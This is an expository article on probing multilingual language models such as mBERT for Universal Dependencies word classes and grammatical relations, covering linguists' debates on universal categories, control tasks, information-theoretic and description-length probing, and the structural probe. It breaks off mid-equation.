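# Probing multilingual language models for word classes, grammatical relations and other shared grammatical categories

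## Word classes, grammatical relations and what a probe is

A multilingual language model is a neural network that learns to predict text in many languages. Its training text has no labels for nouns, verbs, subjects or objects, but researchers have found that small classifiers can recover these categories from the vectors the network computes for each word. A classifier trained on one language often works on another, though less accurately. Researchers call this method probing. The results are relevant to how such networks handle many languages at once, and to a much older debate among linguists about whether all languages share a set of grammatical categories.

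### A sentence in English and Finnish

*Function Words in Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Nivre and Zeman, 2024) compares the nine-word English sentence *The dog will chase the cat from the room* with its four-word Finnish counterpart, *koira jahtaa kissan huoneesta*.

| English | Finnish | Class of the main word | Grammatical relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| the dog | koira | noun | subject of the verb |
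| will chase | jahtaa | verb | root of the sentence |
| the cat | kissan | noun | object of the verb |
| from the room | huoneesta | noun | oblique (a further modifier of the verb) |

A word class, or part of speech, is a property of a word, while a grammatical relation links a word to the word it depends on. In *the dog chases the cat out of the room*, the words *dog*, *cat* and *room* are nouns. If *dog* and *cat* swap places, they are still nouns, but they exchange relations, because English shows who chases whom by word order. Finnish shows it by endings. In the Finnish translation, *koira* (dog) is in the nominative, *kissan* (cat) has an accusative ending, and the ending of *huoneesta* (room) means "out of". A classifier that took the first noun for the subject would be right about both the English sentence and its translation, but it would fail on Finnish sentences that put another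 noun before the subject.

Of the remaining English words, *the* is a determiner, *will* is an auxiliary, and *from* is an adposition, a term that covers both prepositions and postpositions. Finnish has no articles, and it expresses the meaning of *from* with an ending on the noun.

### One set of labels for many languages

These labels come from Universal Dependencies (UD), an annotation scheme intended to fit any language. Nearly every experiment on shared grammatical categories takes its labels from treebanks, which are collections of sentences that annotators have labelled using UD. UD grew out of three earlier schemes, one for relations, one for word classes and one for finer features such as case and tense. De Marneffe and colleagues report that it covered 122 languages by version 2.9.

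UD has 17 word classes. Fourteen cover ordinary words: common nouns, proper nouns, pronouns, main verbs, auxiliaries, adjectives, adverbs, determiners, numerals, adpositions, coordinating conjunctions, subordinating conjunctions, particles and interjections. The other three cover punctuation, symbols and anything else, such as foreign words. UD also has 37 grammatical relations. The main ones classify dependents by where they attach and what kind of element they are. Subjects and objects are core arguments of a verb or other predicate, obliques and adverbial modifiers are its other dependents, and adjectives and possessors attach inside a noun phrase. Another group links function words to content words, and the rest cover coordination, fixed expressions, punctuation and similar cases. Every word except the root depends on exactly one other word, so the relations in a sentence form a tree.

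UD's choice of heads matters a good deal for probing. In *from the room*, UD makes *room* the head and attaches *from* and *the* to it, where many other dependency grammars would make the preposition the head. UD does this to keep its trees parallel across languages. With *room* as head, the English verb links to a noun, just as the Finnish verb links to *huoneesta* ("from the room"). With *from* as head, the English tree would have an extra step with no match in Finnish. So when a probe trained on English relations also succeeds on Finnish, some of that success is due to labels that were designed to make the two languages line up.

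UD's classes are also universal only in a limited sense. De Marneffe and colleagues assume that every word in every language can go into one of the 17 classes, but not that every language uses all 17, and they accept that the criteria for assigning words to classes differ by language. English auxiliaries, for example, form a group partly because they form questions and negatives without *do* (*can you?*, not *do you can?*). That test groups *can* and *must* with *be* and *have*. Another language may have no such test, and its own tests may divide the same meanings differently.

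Universal Dependencies (UD) labels do not always match a language's own grammatical tradition. *Semantic Space of Parts of Speech* (Milička, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) compares UD with national traditions in five European languages. French UD treats *faire* ("to make") as an auxiliary, but French grammars generally do not. Czech UD splits the traditional pronouns into pronouns and determiners, although Czech has no articles and its grammars do not use the term "determiner". A probe output that differs from the UD label is therefore not always a linguistic error.

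### From text to vectors

A language model starts by cutting text into word pieces, which are whole words or fragments of words, and looking up a starting vector for each in a table. In Multilingual BERT (mBERT), which Google trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve of them in mBERT. A layer computes a new vector for each position in two steps. It first mixes in information from other positions, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves (the "attention" mechanism), and then transforms the result at each position separately. In symbols, the vector at position *i* after layer *ℓ* is

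$$\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)} = f_\ell\left(i;\ \mathbf{h}_1^{(\ell-1)}, \ldots, \mathbf{h}_n^{(\ell-1)}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of word pieces and the function $f_\ell$ is whatever layer *ℓ* has learned to do. These vectors are the model's representations. A word has a different one at every layer, so an experimenter has to choose. If the model has split a word such as *huoneesta* into pieces, the experimenter must also decide whether to average their vectors or pick one.

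Unlike older word vectors, these vectors depend on context. Milička and colleagues used word2vec, which gives each word form a single vector wherever it occurs. They trained a classifier to predict UD word classes through a bottleneck of only three numbers and plotted roughly the 10,000 most frequent forms of each language in that space. In French, nouns, verbs and adjectives formed separate arms that met at words such as *oublié*, which is an adjective in one sentence ("forgotten") and part of a verb in another (*j'ai oublié*, "I forgot"). Word2vec has to represent both uses with the same vector, whereas a language model computes a new vector for each occurrence, so its layers can distinguish them. But the example also shows that much word-class information is available without context, because most words nearly always belong to the same class.

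Encoder models and decoder models differ in which positions a layer can draw on. In an encoder model such as mBERT, every position draws on the whole sentence, both before and after it. During training, the developers hide some of the word pieces, about 15 percent in BERT. For each gap, the model assigns a probability to every piece in its vocabulary, and the developers adjust the weights to make the original piece more probable. They also trained BERT models to predict whether one passage followed another in the source. In a decoder model such as Meta's LLaMA, position *i* draws only on positions 1 to *i*, and the developers train the model to predict the next word piece at every point in the text. Most of today's chatbots are decoder models.

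When a decoder model computes its vector for *dog* in the example sentence, it has processed only *The dog*. Without the verb, *dog* could still turn out not to be the subject of *chase*. The Finnish nominative *koira* provides more information about its grammatical relation at the same point. Low accuracy on relations in a decoder model may therefore be due to words the model had not yet processed. Using the vectors of both words in a relation helps, because the later word's vector can include information about the earlier word.

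Both kinds of model learn from plain text. Their developers supply no labels for word classes or relations, no dictionaries and no grammar rules. They also supply no translation pairs, as a Stanford AI Lab blog post stresses in the case of mBERT. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Are Structural Concepts Universal in Transformer Language Models?*, chose mBERT and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA because anything these models have in common across languages must come from the raw text. That text still contains some hints, since numerals, names and loanwords recur in many languages, and web pages sometimes contain a passage along with its translation. However, the developers do not mark such passages as having the same meaning.

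### What linguists mean by "universal"

A classifier might find nouns and subjects in forty languages. Whether these are the same categories in every language depends on what nouns and subjects are, and linguists disagree about that.

Baker (2010), in *Lexical categories and the nature of the grammar*, argues that all natural languages have essentially the same three-way distinction between nouns, verbs and adjectives. Baker grants that a language without one of the three is imaginable, so the claim is about languages that exist, and a counterexample could refute it. Linguists argue at length over whether single languages have all three classes. A 2012 issue of Theoretical Linguistics, *Are lexical categories universal?*, was devoted to Chamorro, a language of the Mariana Islands. In it, Sandra Chung argued that Chamorro has all three, and several linguists replied that they doubted such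 evidence could settle the question.

Haspelmath (2010) explains the reason for the doubt in *Comparative concepts and descriptive categories in crosslinguistic studies*. Linguists identify a category in a language by tests, such as which endings a word takes or where it can appear in a sentence. The tests that pick out adjectives in Russian are quite different from those for Mandarin, and many tests cannot be run in many languages. No principle determines which tests should count, so whether Thai *dii* ("good") is a verb or an adjective has no correct answer and depends on the tests a linguist prefers. Haspelmath concludes that each language has its own categories and that linguists cannot equate them across languages, however similar they look.

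Comparing languages then requires what Haspelmath calls comparative concepts, which are definitions that linguists create for the purpose, using only notions that apply to any language. An adjective in this sense is a word for a descriptive property that can narrow down what a noun refers to. Words that a language's own grammar treats as verbs can still be adjectives in this sense. A dative case is one that marks the recipient of verbs like *give* when the language marks the thing given differently. The Russian Dative and the Finnish Allative fit this definition, but the Dative-Accusative of Nivkh, a language of the Russian Far East, does not, despite its name. Comparative concepts can be more or less useful but not right or wrong. Haspelmath says that they are "not psychologically real", and speakers do not need them.

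Other linguists think this separation is too sharp. Reiner replies in *Comparative concepts are not a different kind of thing* that Haspelmath's concepts are crosslinguistic categories under another name, and Lander and Arkadiev (2016) argue that these concepts need not be independent of the categories of particular languages.

William Croft also denies that word classes carry over from one language to another. Linguists define the English adjective by the slots it fills: *a tall tree*, *that tree is tall*, *taller*, *very tall*. Each slot is part of an English construction, and English constructions arose at some time and will one day disappear. In *Comparative Concepts*, Croft therefore treats the English adjective as a historical individual, comparable to a biological species, which cannot also occur in Finnish. Functions do recur across languages, such as referring to an object or attributing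 a property to it. Croft calls any pairing of a form with a given function a construction. He calls a way of forming such a construction a strategy if linguists can describe it for any language.

For example, Croft compares Guaraní, spoken in South America, with Avar, spoken in the Caucasus. Guaraní puts verbal inflection on the predicate in both "he laughs" and "I am warm". Avar uses verbal inflection only for events, and uses a form of "be" in both "the boy is strong" and "my brother is a teacher". Words for properties therefore behave like verbs in Guaraní and like nouns in Avar. We can compare how the two languages say that something has a property, but asking which one has "real" adjectives is unproductive.

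Croft still believes in conditional universals, which state what a language has if it has something else. *Linguistic Universals* (2025) describes most known universals as conditional, and generalisations of the form "all languages have X" as quite rare. The universals for word classes concern three favoured pairings: object words for referring, property words for modifying and action words for predicating. Haspelmath, in *Word-class universals and language-particular analysis*, restates them as three universals. If a language has a special marker for predication, such as the English *is*, it uses the marker with object or property words (*is a student*, *is big*) and does not reserve it for action words. The rule also allows a language to use no marker, as in the Russian equivalent of "Misha is a student". Likewise, a language with special markers for modification or reference uses them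 with the unusual pairings, whether or not it also uses them with the favoured ones. The explanation is that speakers use the favoured pairings far more often, so listeners need no extra signal for them. Haspelmath holds that the question of whether nouns, verbs and adjectives are distinct in all languages "has no clear answer".

None of these works is about language models, so we can only infer what each side should conclude from a probing experiment. A universalist like Baker should expect a three-way division in the representations of every language, including languages where the division is disputed. The evidence would be stronger if the division emerged without labels. High accuracy on UD labels would be weak support, because annotators have already sorted the words of every language into the same classes, and a probe trained on those labels can't reveal that a language lacks one of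 them.

For Haspelmath, the same accuracy would show that the model's vectors contain enough information to decide whether a word fits a comparative concept. Xu and colleagues interpret their own results in roughly this way, treating UD's categories as standards for comparing languages. Successful transfer from English to Finnish would show that two language-particular categories are similar, which Haspelmath never doubted. It would be more interesting if a model used the same internal category for both languages, but that would not refute him either. In a footnote he allows that learners of different languages might "somehow converge on the same categories", for instance because the categories are so useful. A network trained on a hundred languages is also a single learner under pressure to represent them all compactly, so shared categories in the network are poor evidence that a hundred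 communities of speakers share categories.

Croft's view makes the most detailed prediction. Transfer should work best for the favoured pairings of meaning and use, such as a word for an object used to refer. It should work worse for less typical pairings, such as a word for a property used as a predicate, where Guaraní and Avar differ. An average accuracy over all nouns or all adjectives would hide this pattern, so researchers would have to break the errors down by meaning and use.

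### The probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's representation of a word as input and predicts a linguistic label. The experimenter runs annotated sentences through the model, saves the vectors from one layer, and trains the classifier to predict the labels from the vectors. The model stays frozen, so training changes only the probe's weights. The experimenter then tests the probe on sentences that were not used in training.

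A linear probe may only weight and add the numbers in the vector. For a representation **h** with *d* numbers and a set of *K* labels, it has a weight vector $\mathbf{w}_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each label *k*, and computes

$$p(y = k \mid \mathbf{h}) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_j)}$$

The term $\mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_k$ is a score for label *k*, and the rest of the formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training searches for the weights that make the correct labels as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of $-\log p(y \mid \mathbf{h})$ over the training words. For example, if **h** = (2, 1), the noun weights are (1, 0), the verb weights are (0, 1) and the constants are zero, then the scores are 2 for noun and 1 for verb, and the probability of noun is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$,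 or about 0.73. The border between any two labels is a flat surface in the space of representations, with, for example, nouns mostly on one side and verbs on the other.

Such a probe has 17 × 768 weights and 17 constants, or 13,073 numbers, when it sorts mBERT's 768-number vectors into UD's 17 word classes. A relation involves two words, so a probe for relations usually takes both words' vectors, either joined end to end or subtracted one from the other. Some experiments use a similar method, the prototype classifier, which assigns a word to the category whose average vector is nearest to the word's own.

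A linear probe can compute little on its own, so its success is better evidence of how the model has arranged the information than a complex probe's would be. The Stanford AI Lab post compares this to vision. A complex enough program could tell from the retina's raw signals whether a person is looking at a cat, but nobody would conclude that the retina has a concept of cats, because the program would have worked out the answer itself. A linear probe can still memorise words: if *dog* is always a noun in the training sentences, the probe can learn to recognise *dog*. Researchers use control tasks with arbitrary labels to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation.

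A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success, because a model may encode information that the probe cannot extract. If a model gave two numbers in its representation the same sign for nouns and opposite signs for verbs, those numbers would fully distinguish the classes, but no linear probe on them could separate nouns from verbs.

### Readout, shared encoding and use

Probing papers tend to speak of what a model "knows" or "represents", and these words run together three questions that need different experiments.

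To test whether a grammatical category can be read from a model's representations, researchers train a probe on sentences in one language and test it on different sentences in the same language. High accuracy means that the representations contain the information in a form the probe can use. It doesn't show that the representation is shared across languages, because a model could represent subjects differently in each language and still pass this test in all of them.

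Cross-lingual transfer is the usual test of whether a model encodes a category the same way across languages. Researchers train a probe on English and apply it, unchanged, to Finnish representations. If accuracy holds up, the directions that separate nouns from verbs in English also separate them in Finnish. A failed transfer is ambiguous because the categories could still have the same arrangement in both languages, with the same distances between them, but point in different directions. For example, if the Finnish vectors were an exact copy of the English ones turned by some rotation $R$, a probe with English weights $W$ could fail badly on Finnish, while one with weights $WR^{\top}$ would do as well there as $W$ does on English. Some researchers therefore compare the arrangements directly, and a pair of languages can score well on that measure and poorly on transfer.

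Neither kind of probing can show whether the model uses the category, because a probe may pick up information that has no effect on the model's predictions. To test for use, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they change the part of the representation that seems to carry the category and observe the effect on the output. For example, after *the dog*, a model should give *chases* a higher probability than *chase*. If altering the supposed direction for grammatical number reverses that ranking, and altering a random direction by the same amount does not, the model relies on the direction or on something closely related to it. Researchers can also test this across languages by finding the direction in English, editing the representations of a Finnish sentence along it, and checking whether the ending of the predicted Finnish verb changes.

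## Part-of-speech probes and the controls they need

The simplest probing experiment stays within one language and tests whether a probe can read a word's class from its vector. In English, probes label about 97 percent of words correctly, but some of that score may come from memorising words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that could learn to match the vector of *walk* with the label "verb". Most words keep the same class wherever they appear, so memorising them works well, and we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a probe has done so.

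### Arbitrary labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They worked on English with ELMo, a recurrent network that BERT and its successors soon displaced, so their scores are now dated. The method is still current, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as the standard baseline for a probe.

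A control task starts from the list of word types, that is, distinct word forms as opposed to their separate occurrences. For each type, Hewitt and Liang drew one label at random from the 45 word classes of the Penn Treebank, an English treebank with finer classes than UD. They drew common labels more often than rare ones, to match real text. *Dog* might become an adverb, and it would then be an adverb in every sentence. They trained a probe on these labels using the same vectors as before. Grammar is no help here. The probe has to identify the word from its vector and remember the label, and for words missing from its training sentences it can only guess. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

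$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on arbitrary labels}$$

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer probes, which put one or two layers of intermediate units between the vector and the labels and can therefore draw curved borders between classes. These are scores on ELMo's first layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real word classes | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
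|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on real word classes but by more than 21 points on arbitrary labels. Cutting its 1,000 units to ten barely lowered its accuracy on the real task, so most of its capacity was unnecessary for that task. The most popular way to restrain a probe was dropout, which switches off random units during training, but it did not make the probe more selective. Even the linear probe learned many of the arbitrary labels.

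The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The multilayer probe often labelled *Systems* in *Environmental Systems Co.* as a plural name, although the treebank labels it as a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe combined separate cues for names and plurals into a category that the vectors did not themselves contain. The linear probe made this mistake less often but was worse at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as *rental equipment*.

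Hewitt and Liang ran a second pair of tasks on sentence structure, where the probe has to find the word that each word depends on. In the control version, each word type is randomly assigned to attach always to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by a weighted product of their vectors, reached 89.0 percent accuracy on real structure and 82.4 percent on the control. A probe with one intermediate layer reached 92.3 and 93.0 percent, so its selectivity was negative. Even after both kinds were tuned for selectivity, the best multilayer probe remained more accurate on real structure. Hewitt and Liang took this as a sign that a bilinear probe misses some information about sentence trees, and they did not conclude that researchers should always avoid multilayer probes.

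A selectivity score of 4.5 shows that the probe could have memorised a great deal, but not whether it did so when trained on the real labels, which are more regular. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the vectors with 4.5 points of accuracy and memorisation with the rest.

Testing an English-trained probe on Finnish stops it from succeeding just by recognising words from its training data, because Finnish sentences contain few English words. But if a multilingual model gives *dog* and *koira* (Finnish for "dog") similar vectors because they mean the same thing, a probe that has memorised *dog* as a noun will also label *koira* correctly, even without a general representation of nouns.

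### Untrained networks and vectors without context

Researchers can also keep the real labels and change the vectors. One baseline uses the input layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence. Another uses an untrained network, whose layers have random weights. In the ELMo experiments, the untrained network still received ELMo's trained input vectors, so the comparison shows only the effect of training the layers above them.

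*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) reports scores for all three conditions. On English word classes, a probe reached 91.3 percent accuracy on the input layer, 95.7 percent on the untrained network and 97.8 percent on ELMo's trained first layer. Most of the accuracy is therefore available without any context. Most of the remaining gain comes from mixing in neighbouring words, which even random weights do. For example, if a word's vector contains traces of a preceding *the*, a probe can learn that nouns tend to follow *the*. Training the layers adds only about two points. On grammatical relations, the probe reached only 80.9 percent on the input layer, compared with 90.3 percent on the untrained network and 94.0 percent on the trained one.

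Accuracy alone can make a trained network look barely better than an untrained one. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe reached 96.3 percent on the untrained network and 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer, but selectivity was 20.6 points on the former and 31.4 on the latter. The probe had more difficulty memorising arbitrary labels from the trained layer, where word identity is less accessible, so Hewitt and Liang argue that its accuracy there must come from something other than word identity. They apply the same reasoning to ELMo's two layers. The probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2 percent) than on the second, but less selective (26.0 points), so the first layer's lead may come from word identity rather than a better representation of word classes.

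### How much information a vector can hold

Control tasks and baselines both assume that a good experiment separates what the vectors contain from what the probe has learned. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject that assumption. They start from mutual information, which measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *T* is the label of a word and *R* is its vector, then

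$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where *H(T)* is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector, in bits, and *H(T | R)* is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second quantity directly, but a probe gives an upper limit on it. The average of $-\log_2 p$, where *p* is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label, is never smaller than the true remaining uncertainty. A better probe brings the estimate closer to the truth. On this view researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex, and a restricted probe merely underestimates what the vectors contain.

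The second step of the argument undermines the whole exercise. Let *S* be the sentence. The model computes its vectors from *S* by a fixed procedure, and processing cannot add information about the labels, so *I(T;R)* cannot exceed *I(T;S)*. Suppose also that no two sentences ever produce the same vector. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since there is a continuum of possible vectors and only a countable number of sentences. Then one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from the vector, so the model has lost nothing either, and

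$$I(T;R) = I(T;S)$$

A vector from mBERT therefore contains exactly as much information about word classes as the text does. The proof does not depend on training, so it should apply equally to a network with random weights if its vectors are also distinct. The amount of information cannot show what a model has learned. Models can differ in how easily a probe can extract that information, and Pimentel and colleagues ask for a rigorous measure of this but do not offer one.

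They also object to control tasks in particular. The best way to solve a control task is to look up the label each word had in training, so preferring selective probes means preferring probes that memorise badly, even though learning words is a large part of learning a language. Control tasks also remove ambiguity by giving a word like *love* one label, although it is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem. Its method prompts the language model for the answer instead of using a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48 percent on arbitrary labels, less than 20 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other tests suggested the opposite. It attributes the conflict to the assumption that vectors can't contain the answers to a random task, but a vector that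 identifies the word contains everything the task requires except the list of labels.

Pimentel and colleagues then measured how much mBERT's vectors add to vectors without context. They used UD labels in eleven languages and compared mBERT with fastText, which gives each word form one fixed vector. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. FastText vectors reduced it to 0.39 bits and mBERT vectors to 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4 percent of the initial uncertainty. In Finnish, fastText left 0.19 bits and mBERT 0.25, so the contextual vectors did worse. They did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages: Czech, English, Korean, Marathi and Urdu. For grammatical relations they did better in all eleven, with gains from 1.2 percent in Turkish to 12.2 percent in English.

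A true loss is impossible under Pimentel and colleagues' own theory, because one could recover the word from the mBERT vector and look up its fastText vector. They attribute the negative results to probes that could not learn to do this from limited data. FastText is also a strong baseline. It learns from large amounts of text in each language, and it uses the letter sequences inside words, which may help in Finnish and Turkish, where endings carry a lot of grammar. When they replaced fastText with vectors that initially held no information about any word, mBERT was ahead in every language, by 7 to 31 percent. Their results are good evidence that word classes are a weak test of what context contributes, but poor evidence that mBERT has learned little about word classes, since fastText vectors are also learned from plain text.

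### Counting the bits it takes to learn the labels

Voita and Titov measure how easily a probe can predict labels from vectors. They imagine that Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, sending a label to which the probe gives probability *p* takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so labels that the probe predicts confidently and correctly take almost no bits. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe at the start, so the code needs extra bits to make up for that.

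In the version that is easier to run, called online coding, Alice sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels at full price. With 45 classes this is about 5.5 bits each. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and Alice uses the probe's probabilities to send the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the amount each time. With *K* classes, *m* portions $B_1, \ldots, B_m$ and *n* labels in the first portion, the total length is

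$$L = n \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{m} \sum_{j \in B_s} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{s-1}(j)}$$

where $q_{s-1}(j)$ is the probability that a probe trained on the first $s-1$ portions gives to the correct label of word *j*. If a few hundred examples are enough to reveal the pattern, nearly all later labels are cheap. If the probe must meet each word before it can label it, the code stays expensive for much longer. A second version, variational coding, charges for the probe's weights directly and removes units that do not earn their cost.

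On ELMo's first layer, the online code took 96 kilobits for the real word classes and 515 for arbitrary labels. The code for the real classes was 53 times shorter than one that spends the same number of bits on every label. The advantage of description length over accuracy is clearest at the input layer. A probe there was more accurate on arbitrary labels (96.3 percent) than on real ones (93.7 percent), because arbitrary labels never depend on context, but the code for the arbitrary labels was still much longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. The arbitrary labels gave higher accuracy in eight of them but a shorter code in none.

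Voita and Titov's variational probe had the capacity to memorise but did not need it to learn real word classes. The probe started with two intermediate layers of 1,000 units each. After it was trained to predict real word classes from ELMo's first layer, 55 and 35 units remained, compared with 272 and 260 after training on arbitrary labels.

Description length also showed a larger gap between trained and untrained networks than accuracy did. Their accuracies on word classes differed by only two points, but the online code was 192 kilobits long with the trained vectors and 294 with the untrained ones. This is compatible with the proof by Pimentel and colleagues, because two sets of vectors may contain the same information even if the rule that extracts it is simple for one set and complicated for the other. Description length still depends on the type of probe the experimenter chooses, though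 in these tests the choice mattered little.

### Newer models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, ran probes with control labels on 25 models, from BERT to the decoder models Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. They tested inflection (such as plural or past tense) and the lexeme (the dictionary word that *walk* and *walked* share), but not word classes. The paper's earlier title, *Echoes of BERT*, refers to studies such as *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), which matched the steps of traditional language processing to different regions of BERT.

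The results for inflection resembled those for word classes in ELMo. Linear probes identified inflection with more than 90 percent accuracy in most layers for five of the languages, and with 80 to 90 percent accuracy for Turkish. Selectivity was between 40 and 60 points. Linear probes were again more selective than multilayer ones, so this finding holds for both a recurrent network and models trained on trillions of words.

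For lexemes, accuracy started high and fell in later layers (from 95 to 25 percent in Turkish), while selectivity stayed near zero throughout. Li and Subramani conclude that the early accuracy comes mostly from surface correlations. But selectivity should be near zero here whatever the vectors contain, because a word form nearly always belongs to a single lexeme. The real task, like the control task, therefore consists mostly of identifying the form and recalling its label. Selectivity is informative only when the real labels have a pattern that goes beyond individual words.

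Li and Subramani also edited the vectors. To turn a past tense into an *-ing* form, they subtracted the average past-tense vector from the average *-ing* vector and added the difference to the vector of a word such as *jumped*. In most models this changed the probe's answer. In models where a few directions dominate the middle layers, the edit had less effect in those layers, although probe accuracy remained high. They measured the effect on the probe and not on the text the model then produced, so the experiment still tests only what a probe can read from the vectors.

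Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, moved closer to the training process. They followed two English decoder models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, through 19 checkpoints and measured the selectivity of linear probes for twelve properties, UD word class among them. They wanted to know whether training presses on a property before probes can read it. At each position in a text, one can compute the direction in which a small change to the vector would alter the model's prediction error fastest. Wang and colleagues calculated what share $\pi$ of these error gradients (in squared length) falls within the directions that a probe uses. Their measure, Concept Energy, compares the probe for the real labels with a probe for arbitrary ones. When both use the same number of directions, it comes to

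$$\text{Concept Energy} = \log_2 \frac{\pi_{\text{real}}}{\pi_{\text{arbitrary}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the real probe's directions capture twice as large a share.

The first peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in selectivity for eleven of the twelve properties in Pythia-410M and for nine in Pythia-1B. Word class was an exception in both models. Its peak coincided with the steepest rise in Pythia-410M and came slightly after it in Pythia-1B. The pattern also depends on using the first peak. When Wang and colleagues instead used the point at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated, that point came before the steepest rise for only four properties in each model.

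From training step 64 onwards, Concept Energy for word class was positive at every layer and checkpoint, so the model's predictions were more sensitive to the word-class directions than to those of a memorising probe. Wang and colleagues warn against citing this as evidence that the model uses word class. In one of their side experiments, on Pythia-410M, probe readout and model behaviour diverged. The probe's selectivity for whether the next verb should be singular or plural rose fastest around step 300, while the model's preference for grammatical over ungrammatical agreement improved fastest around step 1,400.

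### A small part of the vector

High accuracy may suggest that word class takes up much of a representation. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured its share in six English decoder models of two families, Pythia and OPT-BabyLM. They chose 78 word forms that occur at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb, such as *walk*. For each form *i* and class *c* they averaged the vectors over all contexts and split the average into parts:

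$$M_{i,c} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_c + \gamma_{i,c}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is what the word's noun and verb uses share, $\beta_c$ is what all nouns or all verbs share, and $\gamma_{i,c}$ is what is specific to a word in one class, such as *walk* as a verb.

Across the six models, the individual word accounted for 0.657 to 0.846 of the variation in these averages, part of speech for 0.039 to 0.078, and the combination of the two for 0.096 to 0.245. These figures exclude variation from one sentence to the next. In the vectors of single occurrences, the particular context accounted for 56 to 72 percent of the variation, the word for 19 to 38 percent and its part of speech for only 1 to 3 percent. All these figures come from words that switch easily between noun and verb, so they may not hold for words such as *dog*.

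A linear probe can identify a category very accurately even if the category accounts for only 1 percent of the variance, because the probe can ignore every direction except the useful one. For example, if vectors contain 768 numbers that each vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, their total variance is 768. Adding 3 to the first number for nouns and subtracting 3 for verbs, with equally many of each, raises the total to 777, so word class contributes 9 of the 777, or about 1.2 percent. A probe that checks only whether the first number is positive will still be right 99.9 percent of the time, since a mistake requires a random deviation of three standard deviations.

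Real models come close to this arrangement. Houghton and colleagues found that less than 1 percent of the variation between words lies along the direction that separates nouns from verbs, so differences between words hardly affect a probe that uses that direction. But a comparison of whole vectors would mostly reflect differences between words and contexts.

Some information about word class lies outside the shared direction. Houghton and colleagues removed this direction and each word's average vector, then trained a separate probe for each word on what was left. Each word occurred in both classes, so memorizing its usual label could not help. In the largest model of each family, the probes still distinguished noun uses from verb uses with 90 and 94 percent accuracy. When the labels were shuffled within each word, accuracy fell to about 50 percent. Deleting the shared noun–verb direction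 can therefore leave much of the distinction in place.

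## The structural probe and grammatical relations in mBERT

A word-class probe labels one word at a time, but a probe for sentence structure has to recover a whole tree, which involves every pair of words. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning proposed the structural probe, which tries to reconstruct the tree from the distances between a model's vectors. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) applied this probe to eleven languages. A probe trained on one language could partly reconstruct the trees of another. Links such as "subject of" and "object of" also formed separate groups in the model's vectors, although the probe had never received these labels.

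### Trees as distances

The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. In *dog chased cat*, both nouns depend on the verb, so each is one step from *chased* and two steps from the other. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, uses the sentence *The chef who ran to the store was out of food*. The words *the store was out of food* appear consecutively, but the chef is the one out of food. In the tree, *was* is one step from *chef* and four steps from *store*. Anyone who knows all the distances can rebuild the tree by linking the words that are one step apart, though the distances do not show which word in each pair is the head.

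A model's vectors contain much besides sentence structure, so the raw distances between them are unlikely to match the tree. The structural probe therefore multiplies each vector by a matrix *B* before it measures the squared distance:

$$d_B(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_j) = \lVert B\mathbf{h}_i - B\mathbf{h}_j \rVert^2$$

For mBERT, *B* has 768 columns and as many rows as the experimenter chooses. Each row picks out one direction in the vector, and together these directions make up the syntactic subspace. Training searches for the matrix that brings the squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances $d_T$, over all pairs of words in all training sentences:

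$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{n_s^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(i,j) - d_B(i,j) \right|$$

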